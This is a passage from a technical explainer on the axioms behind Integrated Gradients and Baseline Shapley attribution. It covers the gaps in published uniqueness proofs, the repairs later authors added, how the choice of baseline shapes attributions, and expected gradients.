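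Baseline Shapley satisfies demand monotonicity but fails proportionality, and Integrated Gradients does the reverse. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that no cost-sharing method has every desirable property and think the same may be true of attribution methods. The loan applicant has good reason to prefer Baseline Shapley. An analyst has good reason to prefer Integrated Gradients if the dataset could list a person's wages either as one total or separately for each of five jobs.

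## Whether the axioms single out Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan claimed in 2017 that Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies a certain set of axioms. If so, anyone who accepts the axioms has to accept the method. But their argument for uniqueness has gaps, and later theorems close them only by adding axioms.

### The argument of 2017

Sundararajan and colleagues argue in two steps:

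1. Path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness.
2. Among path methods, only Integrated Gradients preserves symmetry.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* proves the claim about symmetry. For the claim about path methods, it cites Eric Friedman's *Paths and Consistency in Additive Cost Sharing* (2004), on the grounds that cost sharing is mathematically the same problem as attribution with a baseline of zero.

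Friedman's theorem concerns cost functions that are continuously differentiable, equal zero when nobody demands anything, and never fall as demand rises. It also considers only sharing rules that never give anyone a negative share. Under these assumptions, a rule satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy exactly when it is an ensemble of monotone path methods. (Friedman needs only the part of linearity that deals with sums.)

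We build an ensemble by choosing a probability distribution over the monotone paths from baseline to input and averaging the paths' attributions under it. The distribution may depend on the baseline and the input but not on the function. Integrated Gradients puts all the probability on the straight line. Baseline Shapley divides it equally among the n! paths that move one feature at a time from its baseline value to its input value.

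So even for costs, Friedman's theorem allows more than single paths. An average of path methods satisfies the same four axioms, so Lundstrom and colleagues read "path methods" in the 2017 claim as ensembles of monotone path methods.

### A loop that satisfies the axioms

Models don't meet Friedman's assumptions. A network's output can fall as a feature rises, and completeness then requires some negative attributions. Once we allow negative attributions, we also admit paths that double back. Take F = x1·x2 with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), and let the path go once around the unit square before it heads for the input:

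| Stretch of the path | Change in F | x1 gets | x2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) to (1, 1) | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) to (0, 1) | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) to (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) to (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) to (1, 1) | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | +1 | −1 | 2 |

The attributions add up to 1, as completeness requires. Linearity, dummy and implementation invariance hold because the method only integrates partial derivatives. But the method is a counterexample to the claim about path methods, because no ensemble of monotone paths can give x1 an attribution of −1 here. Both partial derivatives are non-negative on the square, so every monotone path, and every average of such paths, gives both features non-negative attributions.

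Further axioms from the usual list don't exclude the loop. If we stretch it to fit the box between any baseline and input, the resulting method satisfies affine scale invariance, because a change of units stretches the box and the path together. It also satisfies Sensitivity(a), because when only one feature differs between baseline and input, the box collapses to a line segment and the method attributes the whole change in the prediction to that feature.

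Lundstrom and colleagues use a similar loop to dispute the claim in *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) that only path methods satisfy dummy, linearity, completeness and affine scale invariance.

The loop is arguably a path method too, because the formal definition of 2017 doesn't require monotone paths, although the surrounding text describes paths that move monotonically between the two points. Under the wider definition, the loop is no longer a counterexample, but the claim then has no proof, because Friedman's theorem covers only monotone paths.

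### Non-decreasing positivity

In cost sharing, the ban on negative shares excludes the loop. Lundstrom and colleagues adapt this ban to models with an axiom they call non-decreasing positivity. They call F non-decreasing from x' to x if its output never falls along any monotone path from x' to x. The axiom is

if F is non-decreasing from x' to x, then Ai(x, x', F) ≥ 0 for every feature i.

The loop violates the axiom by giving x1 an attribution of −1. The axiom is easy to accept, because a negative attribution is hard to interpret when moving a feature towards its input value never lowers the output.

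With this axiom, the claim about path methods becomes a theorem. For continuously differentiable models, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is an ensemble of monotone path methods. The proof turns the model into a cost function, using the same sign reversals and added linear function that related predictions to costs earlier, and then applies Friedman's theorem. The result is a cost function only inside the box between baseline and input, so the proof must also show that the attributions don't depend on F outside the box. If G and H agree in the box, then G − H and H − G are both zero there, and therefore non-decreasing, so neither has a negative attribution. By linearity, the attributions of these two differences are opposites, so they are all zero, and G and H have the same attributions.

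Lundstrom and colleagues extend the theorem to networks in which each layer is a real-analytic function (one that a power series describes near each point, such as tanh) or takes a maximum, as ReLU does. The same ensemble then gives the attributions wherever the method is defined, provided that almost all its paths spend at most a negligible part of their length on kinks. For max(x1, x2) between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the paths of Baseline Shapley meet this condition, but the straight line doesn't because it runs along the kink at x1 = x2.

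### The conjecture about paths that double back

Lundstrom and colleagues also conjecture that, without the new axiom, completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance characterise ensembles of paths, monotone or not, as long as the paths in each ensemble have a maximum length.

The limit on length is necessary. For x1·x2, each trip around the square moves 1 from x1's attribution to x2's. Suppose a path in the ensemble goes around 2 times with probability 1/2, 4 times with probability 1/4, 8 times with probability 1/8, and so on. Each case adds 1 to the average amount moved, so neither attribution is finite.

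The 2023 characterisations all rely on further axioms, so they don't settle the conjecture. For smooth models, an example shows that the conjecture needs another condition. For a model F with two features, let D be the mixed second derivative ∂²F/∂x1∂x2 at the baseline. Adding D to the Integrated Gradients attribution of x1 and subtracting it from that of x2 gives another method that satisfies all four axioms, because the total doesn't change, D is linear in F, and D is zero if F ignores either feature.

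Consider the case F = x1·sin(k·x2)/k, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The partial derivative with respect to x1 is never larger than 1/k, so an ensemble of paths no longer than L gives x1 at most L/k, which shrinks to zero as k grows. But D equals cos(0) = 1 for every k, so the modified method gives x1 an attribution close to 1, which no ensemble with a maximum path length can match for every k.

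A version of the conjecture could still hold if we also require small slopes to produce small attributions, which non-decreasing positivity ensures. Networks with a kink at the baseline would need a separate argument, because D doesn't exist there.

### Why symmetry doesn't force a straight line

The claim about symmetry has a different gap. The 2017 proof considers two features, i and j, that share a starting value and an ending value, and a path along which their values differ for a while. Both equal a when they separate and b when they meet again. The proof constructs a symmetric function that changes along the path only while the two values differ, when it equals (xi − a)(xj − a). The two attributions are then the areas on either side of the path within the square from (a, a) to (b, b). The path stays on one side of the diagonal, so the areas differ, which violates symmetry.

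Lerma and Lucas found an error in the published function, which has two conflicting values where one feature is below a and the other above b. They repaired it with a product g(xi)·g(xj), where g is flat outside the interval from a to b. The argument then works, but only for features whose values are equal at the baseline and equal at the input. If x1 goes from 0 to 1 while x2 goes from 0 to 2, the symmetry axiom doesn't apply, so it doesn't restrict the path.

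Lerma and Lucas use this freedom to construct a method that follows the straight line when the two features are equal at both endpoints, and generally a curve otherwise. For the running example, F = x1²·x2 from (0, 0) to (1, 2), their path is (t², t² + t), and the attributions are 22/15 and 8/15 instead of the straight line's 4/3 and 2/3. They describe all their paths as monotone, but the path from (0, 0) to (1, 3) has x1 = 4t² − 3t, which falls below zero before it rises.

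Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a counterexample whose paths are always monotone. Feature i follows

xi' + (xi − xi')·t^((xi − xi')²)

so features that change by the same amount move together, and others separate. In the running example the path is (t, 2t⁴). It gives x1 an attribution of 2/3 and x2 an attribution of 4/3, the exact reverse of Integrated Gradients.

Lerma and Lucas admit that such paths are artificial and see no reason to use them instead of straight lines. But the counterexamples show that symmetry must be combined with another axiom. Strengthening symmetry isn't enough, as shown by a version from Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, who tried requiring that, for a symmetric function, swapping the two features' values in both the input and the baseline swaps their attributions. A method can satisfy this by taking a detour between one pair of points and the mirror-image detour between the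 swapped pair. For example, it can go from (1, 0) to (2, 1) through (2, 0), go from (0, 1) to (1, 2) through (0, 2), and follow the straight line everywhere else.

Adding affine scale invariance to symmetry forces the path to be a straight line. By changing units and zero points, we can turn any problem in which every feature changes into one where all features go from 0 to 1. Affine scale invariance requires the path to keep its shape under this conversion. In the converted problem, all features are equal at both ends, so symmetry makes them move together along the diagonal. Converting back gives the straight line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved that Integrated Gradients is the only monotone path method that satisfies symmetry and affine scale invariance, for analytic models and for networks with ReLU or max, wherever Integrated Gradients is defined.

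### Averages remain

This theorem compares only single paths. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that the Shapley value over orders of features, which averages over several paths, also satisfies all their axioms. Baseline Shapley also satisfies affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity, so none of the axioms so far in this section distinguishes it from Integrated Gradients.

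Dividing every feature into k equal pieces and applying the Shapley value to the pieces gives a different method for each k, and all of these methods also satisfy the axioms. In the running example, x1 gets 4/3 − 1/(3k), so the axioms allow infinitely many attributions between 1 and 4/3.

Singling out Integrated Gradients therefore depends largely on the restriction to a single path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify this restriction on the grounds that a single path is the ensemble that needs the least computation. That is a good practical reason to use Integrated Gradients, but it doesn't make 4/3 a better description of the model than 1. To exclude averages on principle, we need an axiom that Integrated Gradients satisfies and the averages don't.

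### Proportionality and the proof of 2020

Sundararajan and Najmi use proportionality for this purpose. They claim that only Integrated Gradients satisfies linearity, dummy, affine scale invariance, symmetry and proportionality. They leave completeness off the list because they treat it as part of the problem's definition. Uniqueness still depends on it, since doubling the Integrated Gradients attributions would give another method that satisfies the other five.

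Their proof rewrites every attribution problem as the difference between two cost-sharing problems, using the sign reversals and the added linear function described earlier. It then applies a cost-sharing theorem from Friedman and Moulin's *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* (1999). This has the same problem as the 2017 proof, because the theorem assumes non-negative shares, which neither linearity nor affine scale invariance guarantees.

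Lundstrom and colleagues show the gap with a single feature and the method A = F(x') − F(x), which reports the change in the output with the wrong sign. The method satisfies linearity and affine scale invariance, and it gives −1 for F(x) = x from 0 to 1. If the reduction were valid, −1 would be the difference between two non-negative cost shares. But the method never gives a positive number for a non-decreasing function, so both shares would have to be zero, and their difference would be zero rather than −1.

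The example violates completeness, so it refutes the reduction but not the final claim about Integrated Gradients. Adding non-decreasing positivity repairs the reduction. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then prove that among all attribution methods, only Integrated Gradients satisfies linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality. The theorem covers analytic models, and networks with ReLU or max wherever Integrated Gradients is defined.

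For polynomials, the conclusion holds even without the new axiom, non-decreasing positivity. The argument is the one Samet and Tauman use for prices, with proportionality in place of consistency. Non-decreasing positivity is needed only to extend the conclusion from polynomials to other functions.

Proportionality therefore decides the result, and it is harder to defend for explaining models than for sharing costs.

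### Symmetric monotonicity

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also adapt an axiom from the economist Peyton Young's work on cost allocation. It concerns a feature's attribution per unit of change, Ai / (xi − xi'). Symmetric monotonicity has two parts:

- Suppose features i and j both change, and ∂F/∂xi ≤ ∂G/∂xj everywhere in the box between baseline and input. Then the attribution per unit of feature i for F is no larger than that of feature j for G.
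- A feature that doesn't change gets zero.

If two slopes are equal everywhere, the inequality holds in both directions, so the attributions per unit are equal too. This is enough to calculate the attributions in the running example without an integral:

1. Start with x1·x2², whose slope with respect to x1 is x2². The function x2³/3 has the same slope with respect to x2. It depends only on x2, which therefore gets all of its increase, 8/3, or 4/3 per unit. So x1 also gets 4/3 per unit for x1·x2², and since x1 changes by 1, its attribution is 4/3.
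2. The output of x1·x2² rises by 4 in total, which leaves 8/3 for x2. This is again 4/3 per unit, because x2 changes by 2.
3. The slope of x1²·x2 with respect to x1 is 2·x1·x2, which is also the slope of x1·x2² with respect to x2. So x1 gets 4/3 for x1²·x2, and x2 gets the remaining 2/3.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn treat all monomials in this way and then approximate other functions by polynomials. They prove that, for analytic models, only Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetric monotonicity. For networks with ReLU or max, they either add non-decreasing positivity as an axiom or restate symmetric monotonicity in terms of small finite changes instead of slopes.

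In any ensemble of monotone paths, a feature's attribution per unit change is a weighted average of its slope over points in the box. Symmetric monotonicity requires these weights to be the same for every feature. Baseline Shapley doesn't meet this requirement, because it averages each feature's slope over the edges along which that feature changes, and those edges differ between features.

Completeness then leaves only the straight line. The function F = (x1 + x2)·(x1 − x2)² is 0 at both (0, 0) and (1, 1), so completeness requires the two attributions between these points to add up to 0. The two slopes add up to 2·(x1 − x2)², which is positive everywhere except on the diagonal. If both slopes have the same weights, the weighted average of this sum must be 0, so all the weight lies on the diagonal. Applying completeness to functions of x1 + x2 alone then shows that the weight is spread evenly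 along the diagonal.

Comparing the same feature in two models is hard to object to, and every ensemble of monotone paths satisfies that requirement. Comparing different features is controversial. If x1 is age in years and x2 is blood pressure in millimetres of mercury, which slope is larger depends on the units. It isn't obvious why a user should want to give both features' slopes the same weights at the same points.

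### From monomials to analytic functions

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's last characterisation starts from the monomial rule, which gives each feature a share equal to its exponent divided by the sum of the exponents. They add an axiom requiring the attributions for F's Taylor polynomials about the baseline to approach the attributions for F as the order l grows. The Taylor polynomial of order l is the polynomial of degree at most l in the differences xi − xi' that has the same derivatives as F at the baseline, up to order l.

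Their theorem is that for analytic functions, Integrated Gradients is the only method that follows the monomial rule and satisfies this axiom. Their statement of the theorem leaves out linearity, but their table of axioms includes it and the proof needs it:

1. A Taylor polynomial is a sum of multiples of monomials. By linearity, any method that follows the monomial rule gives the polynomial the same attributions as Integrated Gradients.
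2. As l grows, the slopes of the Taylor polynomials approach those of F along the whole straight line. Their Integrated Gradients attributions therefore approach those of F.
3. By the Taylor axiom, the method's attributions for the polynomials approach its attributions for F. The sequence is the same in both cases and can have only one limit, so the method gives F the same attributions as Integrated Gradients.

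For F = x1·e^(x2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the Taylor polynomials are partial sums of x1 + x1·x2 + x1·x2²/2 + x1·x2³/6 + ..., and the attributions converge quickly:

| Order of the polynomial | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 1.667 | 0.833 |
| 4 | 1.708 | 0.958 |
| Integrated Gradients for F | 1.718 | 1.000 |

The proof requires the Taylor series to converge all the way from baseline to input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn assume that it does, but this isn't true of every analytic function. The series for the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), about 0 converges only for inputs between −π and π. At x = 4 its Taylor polynomials diverge as their degree increases, so Integrated Gradients itself violates the axiom. Replacing the Taylor polynomials with any polynomials whose slopes approach those of F throughout the box avoids the problem and leaves the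 rest of the proof unchanged.

The continuity axiom doesn't favour Integrated Gradients over Baseline Shapley. If we keep it but divide each monomial equally among its features, the same argument leads to Baseline Shapley, which gives 1.859 and 0.859 for x1·e^(x2). The original argument leads to Integrated Gradients only because its rule for monomials is already the Integrated Gradients formula for them.

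### What has to be accepted for uniqueness

Each of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's four characterisations depends on one assumption that Baseline Shapley fails:

| Deciding assumption | Other axioms | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| The method uses a single monotone path | Symmetry, affine scale invariance | Analytic models; ReLU and max networks |
| Proportionality | Linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity | Analytic models; ReLU and max networks |
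| Symmetric monotonicity | Linearity, completeness, dummy | Analytic models; ReLU and max networks with non-decreasing positivity |
| The monomial rule | Linearity, continuity for Taylor polynomials | Analytic models whose Taylor series converge |

The theorems are useful because they let us choose between short statements instead of formulas. But someone who doubts that x1 should get 4/3 in the running example will probably also doubt that squaring x1 should give it twice the share of x2, and will then dispute the axiom instead of the method. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn take a similar view. They think the less common axioms indicate when Integrated Gradients is preferable, and expect other methods to be preferable in other contexts.

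Baseline Shapley also has a uniqueness claim, which Sundararajan and Najmi derive from linearity, dummy, affine scale invariance, symmetry and demand monotonicity, using the same reduction to cost sharing. Uniqueness is therefore not a reason to choose Integrated Gradients over Baseline Shapley, or the reverse.

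## How the choice of baseline changes the attributions

The uniqueness theorems assume a given baseline and don't show how to choose one, but that choice can matter more than the choice of method. In the running example, F(x1, x2) = x1²·x2 at the input (1, 2), Integrated Gradients attributes 4/3 to x1 and Baseline Shapley attributes 1 when the baseline is (0, 0). Both attribute 0 to x1 when the baseline is (1, 0).

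The calculation for (1, 0) is short. The path is (1, 2t), so x1 never changes and gets nothing. The slope for x2 is x1² = 1 along the whole path, and x2 rises by 2, so it gets the full 2. Other baselines give other attributions:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 5/3 | 1/3 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (2, 1) | 4 | −13/3 | 7/3 |

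Sarpong and Commey express the choice of baseline as the question "Compared to what?" We can think of F as the volume of a box with a square base of side x1 and a height of x2. The baseline (1, 0) is a flat sheet that lacks only height, so height gets all the credit. The baseline (0, 2) is a line that lacks only width, so width gets all the credit. The baseline (2, 1) is a wider, lower box than the input (1, 2), with a volume of 4. Integrated gradients attributes −13/3 to narrowing this box and 7/3 to raising it, so x1's attribution is now negative.

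### Features that equal their baseline value

Because the formula multiplies the average slope by xi − xi', a feature that equals its baseline value always gets zero attribution. With a black baseline, this applies to every black pixel in a photograph. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a blackbird and may rely on its black feathers, even though those pixels get no attribution. The zero is correct for a comparison with a black image, but it misleads a user who wants to know whether the network used the feathers.

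A black baseline also reduces the attributions of dark pixels, because Integrated Gradients multiplies the average slope by their small difference from black. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) used a network trained on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, to compare DeepLIFT with a single black baseline against DeepSHAP, a related method, with 1,000 random training images as baselines. Dark pixels were common in the pictures but got little attribution with the black baseline, and much more with the training images. They found the same bias in Integrated Gradients. The experiment can't establish that the larger attributions are right, because nobody knows how much the network relied on dark pixels, but it's hard to see why brightness alone should limit a pixel's attribution.

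With a white baseline, white pixels, rather than black ones, get no attribution. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, point out that a baseline of any single colour has this problem for pixels of that colour, and that it also arises with other kinds of data. Suppose a medical model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. An all-zero baseline would give blood sugar no attribution for a patient whose level is zero, even though that patient would be at extreme risk.

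One remedy is to average the attributions from a black baseline and a white baseline, as a TensorFlow tutorial does. Every pixel then differs from at least one baseline. But a mid-grey pixel is 1/2 above black and 1/2 below white, so its two attributions cancel if its average gradient is the same along both paths.

### What the common baselines assume

Every baseline contains an assumption about what it means for a feature to be absent.

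| Baseline | What counts as absence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros or a black image | No signal | Dark pixels get little, and zero may be an arbitrary code |
| White image | A blank page | Light pixels get little |
| Blurred copy of the input | No fine detail | Smooth areas get little |
| Random noise | No structure | The attributions depend on the draw |
| Mean of the data | Nothing unusual | The mean may be an impossible input |
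| Neutral or padding token | No meaningful word | The token's vector may affect the model in its own right |
| Example of another class | The features of that class | The attributions depend on the example |

Zero is a natural baseline for light or sound, but for other features it is often only a convention. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate this with a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. With a zero baseline, the attribution to gender for a man is 0 if the data code men as 0, but −10 in an equivalent model if the data code men as 1. They use Baseline Shapley, but Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions for a linear model. Similarly, many image pipelines subtract the average colour before passing a picture to the network, so a vector of zeros represents a uniform grey image, not a black one.

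With the mean as baseline, the attributions don't depend on how gender is coded. But the mean of a yes-or-no feature is a fraction that no real person has. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) raises the same concern about physical systems, where the mean state may never occur. The study used the mean as its baseline for the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of convection whose state circles around two lobes. All three variables got little attribution near the centre of the pattern, largely because the formula multiplies by each variable's difference from the baseline, which is small near the mean.

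A blurred copy of the image, used as the baseline, lacks edges and texture but keeps the broad areas of colour. Sturmfels and colleagues note that this baseline favours fine detail, since a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes when the image is blurred. They also consider a "maximum distance" baseline, which sets each value to whichever end of its range is farther from the original value. No pixel then matches its baseline value, but the baseline is a high-contrast negative of the image and still contains much of its information.

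*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of detecting depression from brain recordings, used two baselines, one of zeros and one of Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the training data. The zeros represent a complete lack of signal. The noise keeps the recording's general statistics but destroys its patterns over time, so comparing the recording with noise brings out the contribution of those patterns.

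Using an example of another class as the baseline suits a narrower question, such as why a network labelled a digit as 3 and not as 8. *GANMEX* uses a generative network to produce baselines for such comparisons. Ideally the baseline is an 8 that closely resembles the input, so that the attributions fall on the few strokes that distinguish the two digits. With a randomly chosen 8, differences in slant and thickness would also receive attributions.

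### The advice of 2017 and its weakness

Sundararajan and colleagues gave two criteria for a good baseline. The model's score at the baseline should be close to zero, so that the attributions can be read as dividing up the input's score. The baseline should also carry no signal, so that the attributions describe only the input.

They added the second criterion because the first is too easy to meet. A tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can bring its score for "elephant" to zero. If the altered photograph were used as the baseline, the attributions could reflect its artificial peculiarities. In the running example, the model outputs exactly zero at four of the five baselines in the table, yet x1's attribution ranges from 0 to 2.

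The second criterion narrows the choice further, but it has no mathematical definition. Sundararajan and colleagues accept both a black image and an image of noise as baselines. They prefer black partly because it may show edges more cleanly, but cleaner edges are not evidence about the network.

The near-zero criterion also works poorly for models that choose between two classes. If a model returns the probability that a patient is ill, a baseline with a score near zero is a patient whom the model predicts with high confidence to be healthy. This may be a useful comparison, but it isn't neutral. A model that predicts a price or a temperature may have no meaningful zero.

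### Baselines for language models

Sundararajan and colleagues use the zero vector as the baseline embedding for text. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so in the limit a word with no importance would have the zero vector. No actual word has this embedding, so the baseline is not a valid input to the model. In their translation system, they set all the embeddings to zero except those of the markers for the start and end of the sentence. Keeping these markers fixed gives them zero attribution, so the whole change in the model's output is attributed to the words.

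Using padding tokens, which fill unused positions in a batch of texts, as a baseline gives the model an input in its usual format. But models normally ignore padding during training, so the token's vector may be zero or arbitrary. A mask token has a clearer meaning in models trained to predict hidden words, because it stands for an unknown word during training.

The baseline can also be another prompt. If the input is "the film was good" and the baseline is "the film was bad", the first three words have the same embeddings in both, so "good" receives the entire change in the output. The other words may have affected how the model processed "good", but the comparison holds them fixed. This is the black-pixel effect again, but here it is useful. Sarpong and Commey list a paraphrase as another possible baseline, which would help show how much the wording matters when the meaning stays the same.

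*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compared several baselines for a model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency (roughly, the sense of acting towards a goal). It compared them on comprehensiveness (how much the score drops when the most important words are deleted) and sufficiency (how well those words alone preserve the score). All the baselines performed similarly. The study used zeros, with 300 steps, since zeros were consistently among the best and gave the most reliable output at the baseline. The choice of baseline may matter more for tasks where a prediction depends on word order or on facts spread over a long prompt.

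### Averaging over many baselines

Instead of choosing one baseline, one can draw many and average the attributions. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, call this method expected gradients. For a distribution D of baselines, usually the training data, feature i receives

EGi = E[(xi − xi') · ∂F/∂xi (x' + t·(x − x'))]

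where E is the average over baselines x' drawn from D and positions t drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. One estimates it as follows:

1. Draw a baseline x' from the training data.
2. Draw a position t between 0 and 1.
3. Compute the gradient at x' + t·(x − x') and multiply each partial derivative by xi − xi'.
4. Repeat this k times and average the results.

Calculating a separate integral for each of 100 baselines, with 50 points each, would take 5,000 gradients. Expected gradients draws a new baseline for every gradient, so 500 gradients can cover 500 baselines. This sampling introduces random error, which falls with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many draws. Sturmfels and colleagues observed that the sum of the attributions converged more slowly than with a single baseline.

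Erion and colleagues needed a method that takes little compute because they used attributions during training, for example to penalise a network when neighbouring pixels get very different attributions. One draw per training example is enough, since the errors average out over many examples. This adds one gradient call per training step, whereas ordinary Integrated Gradients would add hundreds.

Averaging the attributions over several baselines and using the average baseline can give different results. In the running example, suppose the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) are equally likely. The average attributions are 2/3 for x1 and 4/3 for x2, but the attributions from the average baseline, (1/2, 0), are 5/6 and 7/6. Chen, Lundberg and Lee argue for averaging the attributions when the model is non-linear, because this follows from the Shapley value when the absent features are drawn from the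 data.

Implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and affine scale invariance carry over to baseline distributions unchanged. Lundstrom and colleagues restate four other axioms for a random baseline X', and expected gradients satisfies them all:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to F(x) − E[F(X')], the output at the input minus the average output over the baselines.
- Sensitivity(a): if X' differs from x only in feature i, and the average output over the baselines differs from F(x), feature i gets a non-zero attribution.
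- Symmetry: two interchangeable features with equal input values get equal attributions if swapping their baseline values leaves the distribution of X' unchanged.
- Non-decreasing positivity: no attribution is negative if F is non-decreasing from every possible baseline to x.

When attributions are averaged over a distribution of baselines, the symmetry axiom doesn't require the two features to be equal in any individual baseline. For x1·x2 at (1, 1), the baseline (1, 0) gives all the credit to x2, and (0, 1) gives it all to x1. If the two baselines are equally likely, swapping the features leaves the distribution unchanged, and each feature gets 1/2 on average.

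Expected gradients largely removes the black-pixel problem, because a black pixel differs from the same pixel in most training images. But this can create the opposite problem, and *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) criticises the method for often overstating the importance of irrelevant background. The paths also run through unrealistic blends of two unrelated photographs. Choosing D still means choosing a baseline, though data from the task are easier to defend than a colour.

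Other remedies choose the set of baselines more deliberately. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) combines baselines made from black, white, the median colour, the average colour of the image's four corners, and random pixels. It weights each by a fitness score intended to favour more faithful attributions. If the score depends on how the model responds, the weights change with the model, so linearity generally fails. *FRInGe* (2026) describes an approach that samples a set of baselines to approximate the groups of present and absent features in the Shapley value.

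### Drawing baselines from the straight path

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) averages attributions over baselines drawn from the straight line between an ordinary baseline x' and the input x. Each drawn baseline is bs = x' + s·(x − x'), where s is random with density p. This is expected gradients with the baseline distribution confined to that line.

They prove that a single integral gives the same result:

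PSi = (xi − xi') · ∫₀¹ G(t) · ∂F/∂xi (x' + t·(x − x')) dt

Here G(t) is the probability that s is at most t. The path from bs to x passes through position t only if it started at or before t, so the gradient there gets weight G(t). This weight rises from 0 at the original baseline to 1 at the input, without ever decreasing. Because one weighted sum replaces the random draws, the method takes no more computation than Integrated Gradients. For smooth models, the error of a sum over m points shrinks in proportion to 1/m, compared with 1/√m for random sampling.

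Completeness holds for each bs, so the attributions now add up to F(x) minus the average output at the sampled baselines, rather than to F(x) − F(x'). If s is uniform, G(t) = t, and in the running example the attributions are ∫₀¹ t·4t² dt = 1 for x1 and 2·∫₀¹ t·t² dt = 1/2 for x2. Their total is 3/2, which is F(x) = 2 minus the average output along the path, 1/2.

Kamalov and colleagues mainly claim that the attributions are less noisy. They model the gradient as a smooth signal plus noise that is independent at every point of the path. Under this model, the variance of the attribution is multiplied by ∫₀¹ G(t)² dt, which is 1/3 for uniform sampling. They tested this on a linear, a quadratic and a sigmoidal function of three variables, adding artificial noise to the gradients in 1,000 trials. The variance fell from 0.00992 to 0.00333 for the linear function, and the variance ratios for all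 three functions were between 0.33 and 0.34.

These tests confirm the arithmetic, but they don't involve a trained network, and the noise reduction is less impressive given that the attributions also shrink. For F = x1 from 0 to 1, the attribution falls from 1 to 1/2, while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 0.58 of its former value, so the noise grows by about 15% relative to the attribution. In the running example, the relative noise shrinks by about 23%, because the slopes are steepest near the input, where the weights are large.

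Saturation is a more serious problem because the method gives the least weight to the early part of the path, where the network responds most. In most of the GoogLeNet photographs from 2016, the score had flattened out by about t = 0.2. If a score rises evenly up to that point and then stays constant, path-sampled attributions add up to only a tenth of the change in score. The method also keeps the factor xi − xi', so a black pixel still gets zero attribution if the original baseline is black.

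### Comparisons of baselines

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, which proposes a method with a curved path, also tests how much the baseline matters. The researchers explained the predictions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on 500 ImageNet photographs. They scored the explanations with DiffID, which combines a test that restores the highest-ranked pixels first with one that removes them first. Higher scores are better.

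| Method | Zeros | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

For ordinary Integrated Gradients, replacing the baseline of zeros with a blurred copy of the input nearly doubles the score. The method in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* ranks first with zeros and with blur, but Guided Integrated Gradients, another curved-path method, ranks first with the mean colour. With blur, ordinary Integrated Gradients beats the guided version. Comparing the methods only with zeros would therefore exaggerate the advantage of curved paths.

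Earlier studies gave less clear results. Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with Integrated Gradients on 18 benchmarks, using synthetic data with correlated features. Expected gradients scored higher on 17 of them, though usually by only about 2%. They report a p-value of 7.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is the probability of winning at least 17 of 18 fair coin tosses. The benchmarks share the same data and are closely related, so the p-value overstates the evidence.

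In 2020, Sturmfels and colleagues tested baselines using the Inception V4 network and 1,000 correctly classified photographs. They removed the highest-ranked pixels and measured how fast the logit fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the alternatives. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring, which suggests that a test can favour the baseline that resembles its removal method. In a second test, they removed a box around the centre of each heatmap, and all the baselines did only slightly better than random noise. They did not name a best baseline.

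### One neutral baseline, or one for each question

Some researchers still look for a baseline that is neutral for the model. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, argue that a neutral input must lie on the decision boundary, where the network scores the classes equally. Their algorithm searches for points on the boundary and then selects one for each input. They want the sign of an attribution to show which class a feature favours, such as whether a larger hippocampus moves the prediction of an Alzheimer's disease model towards the healthy class.

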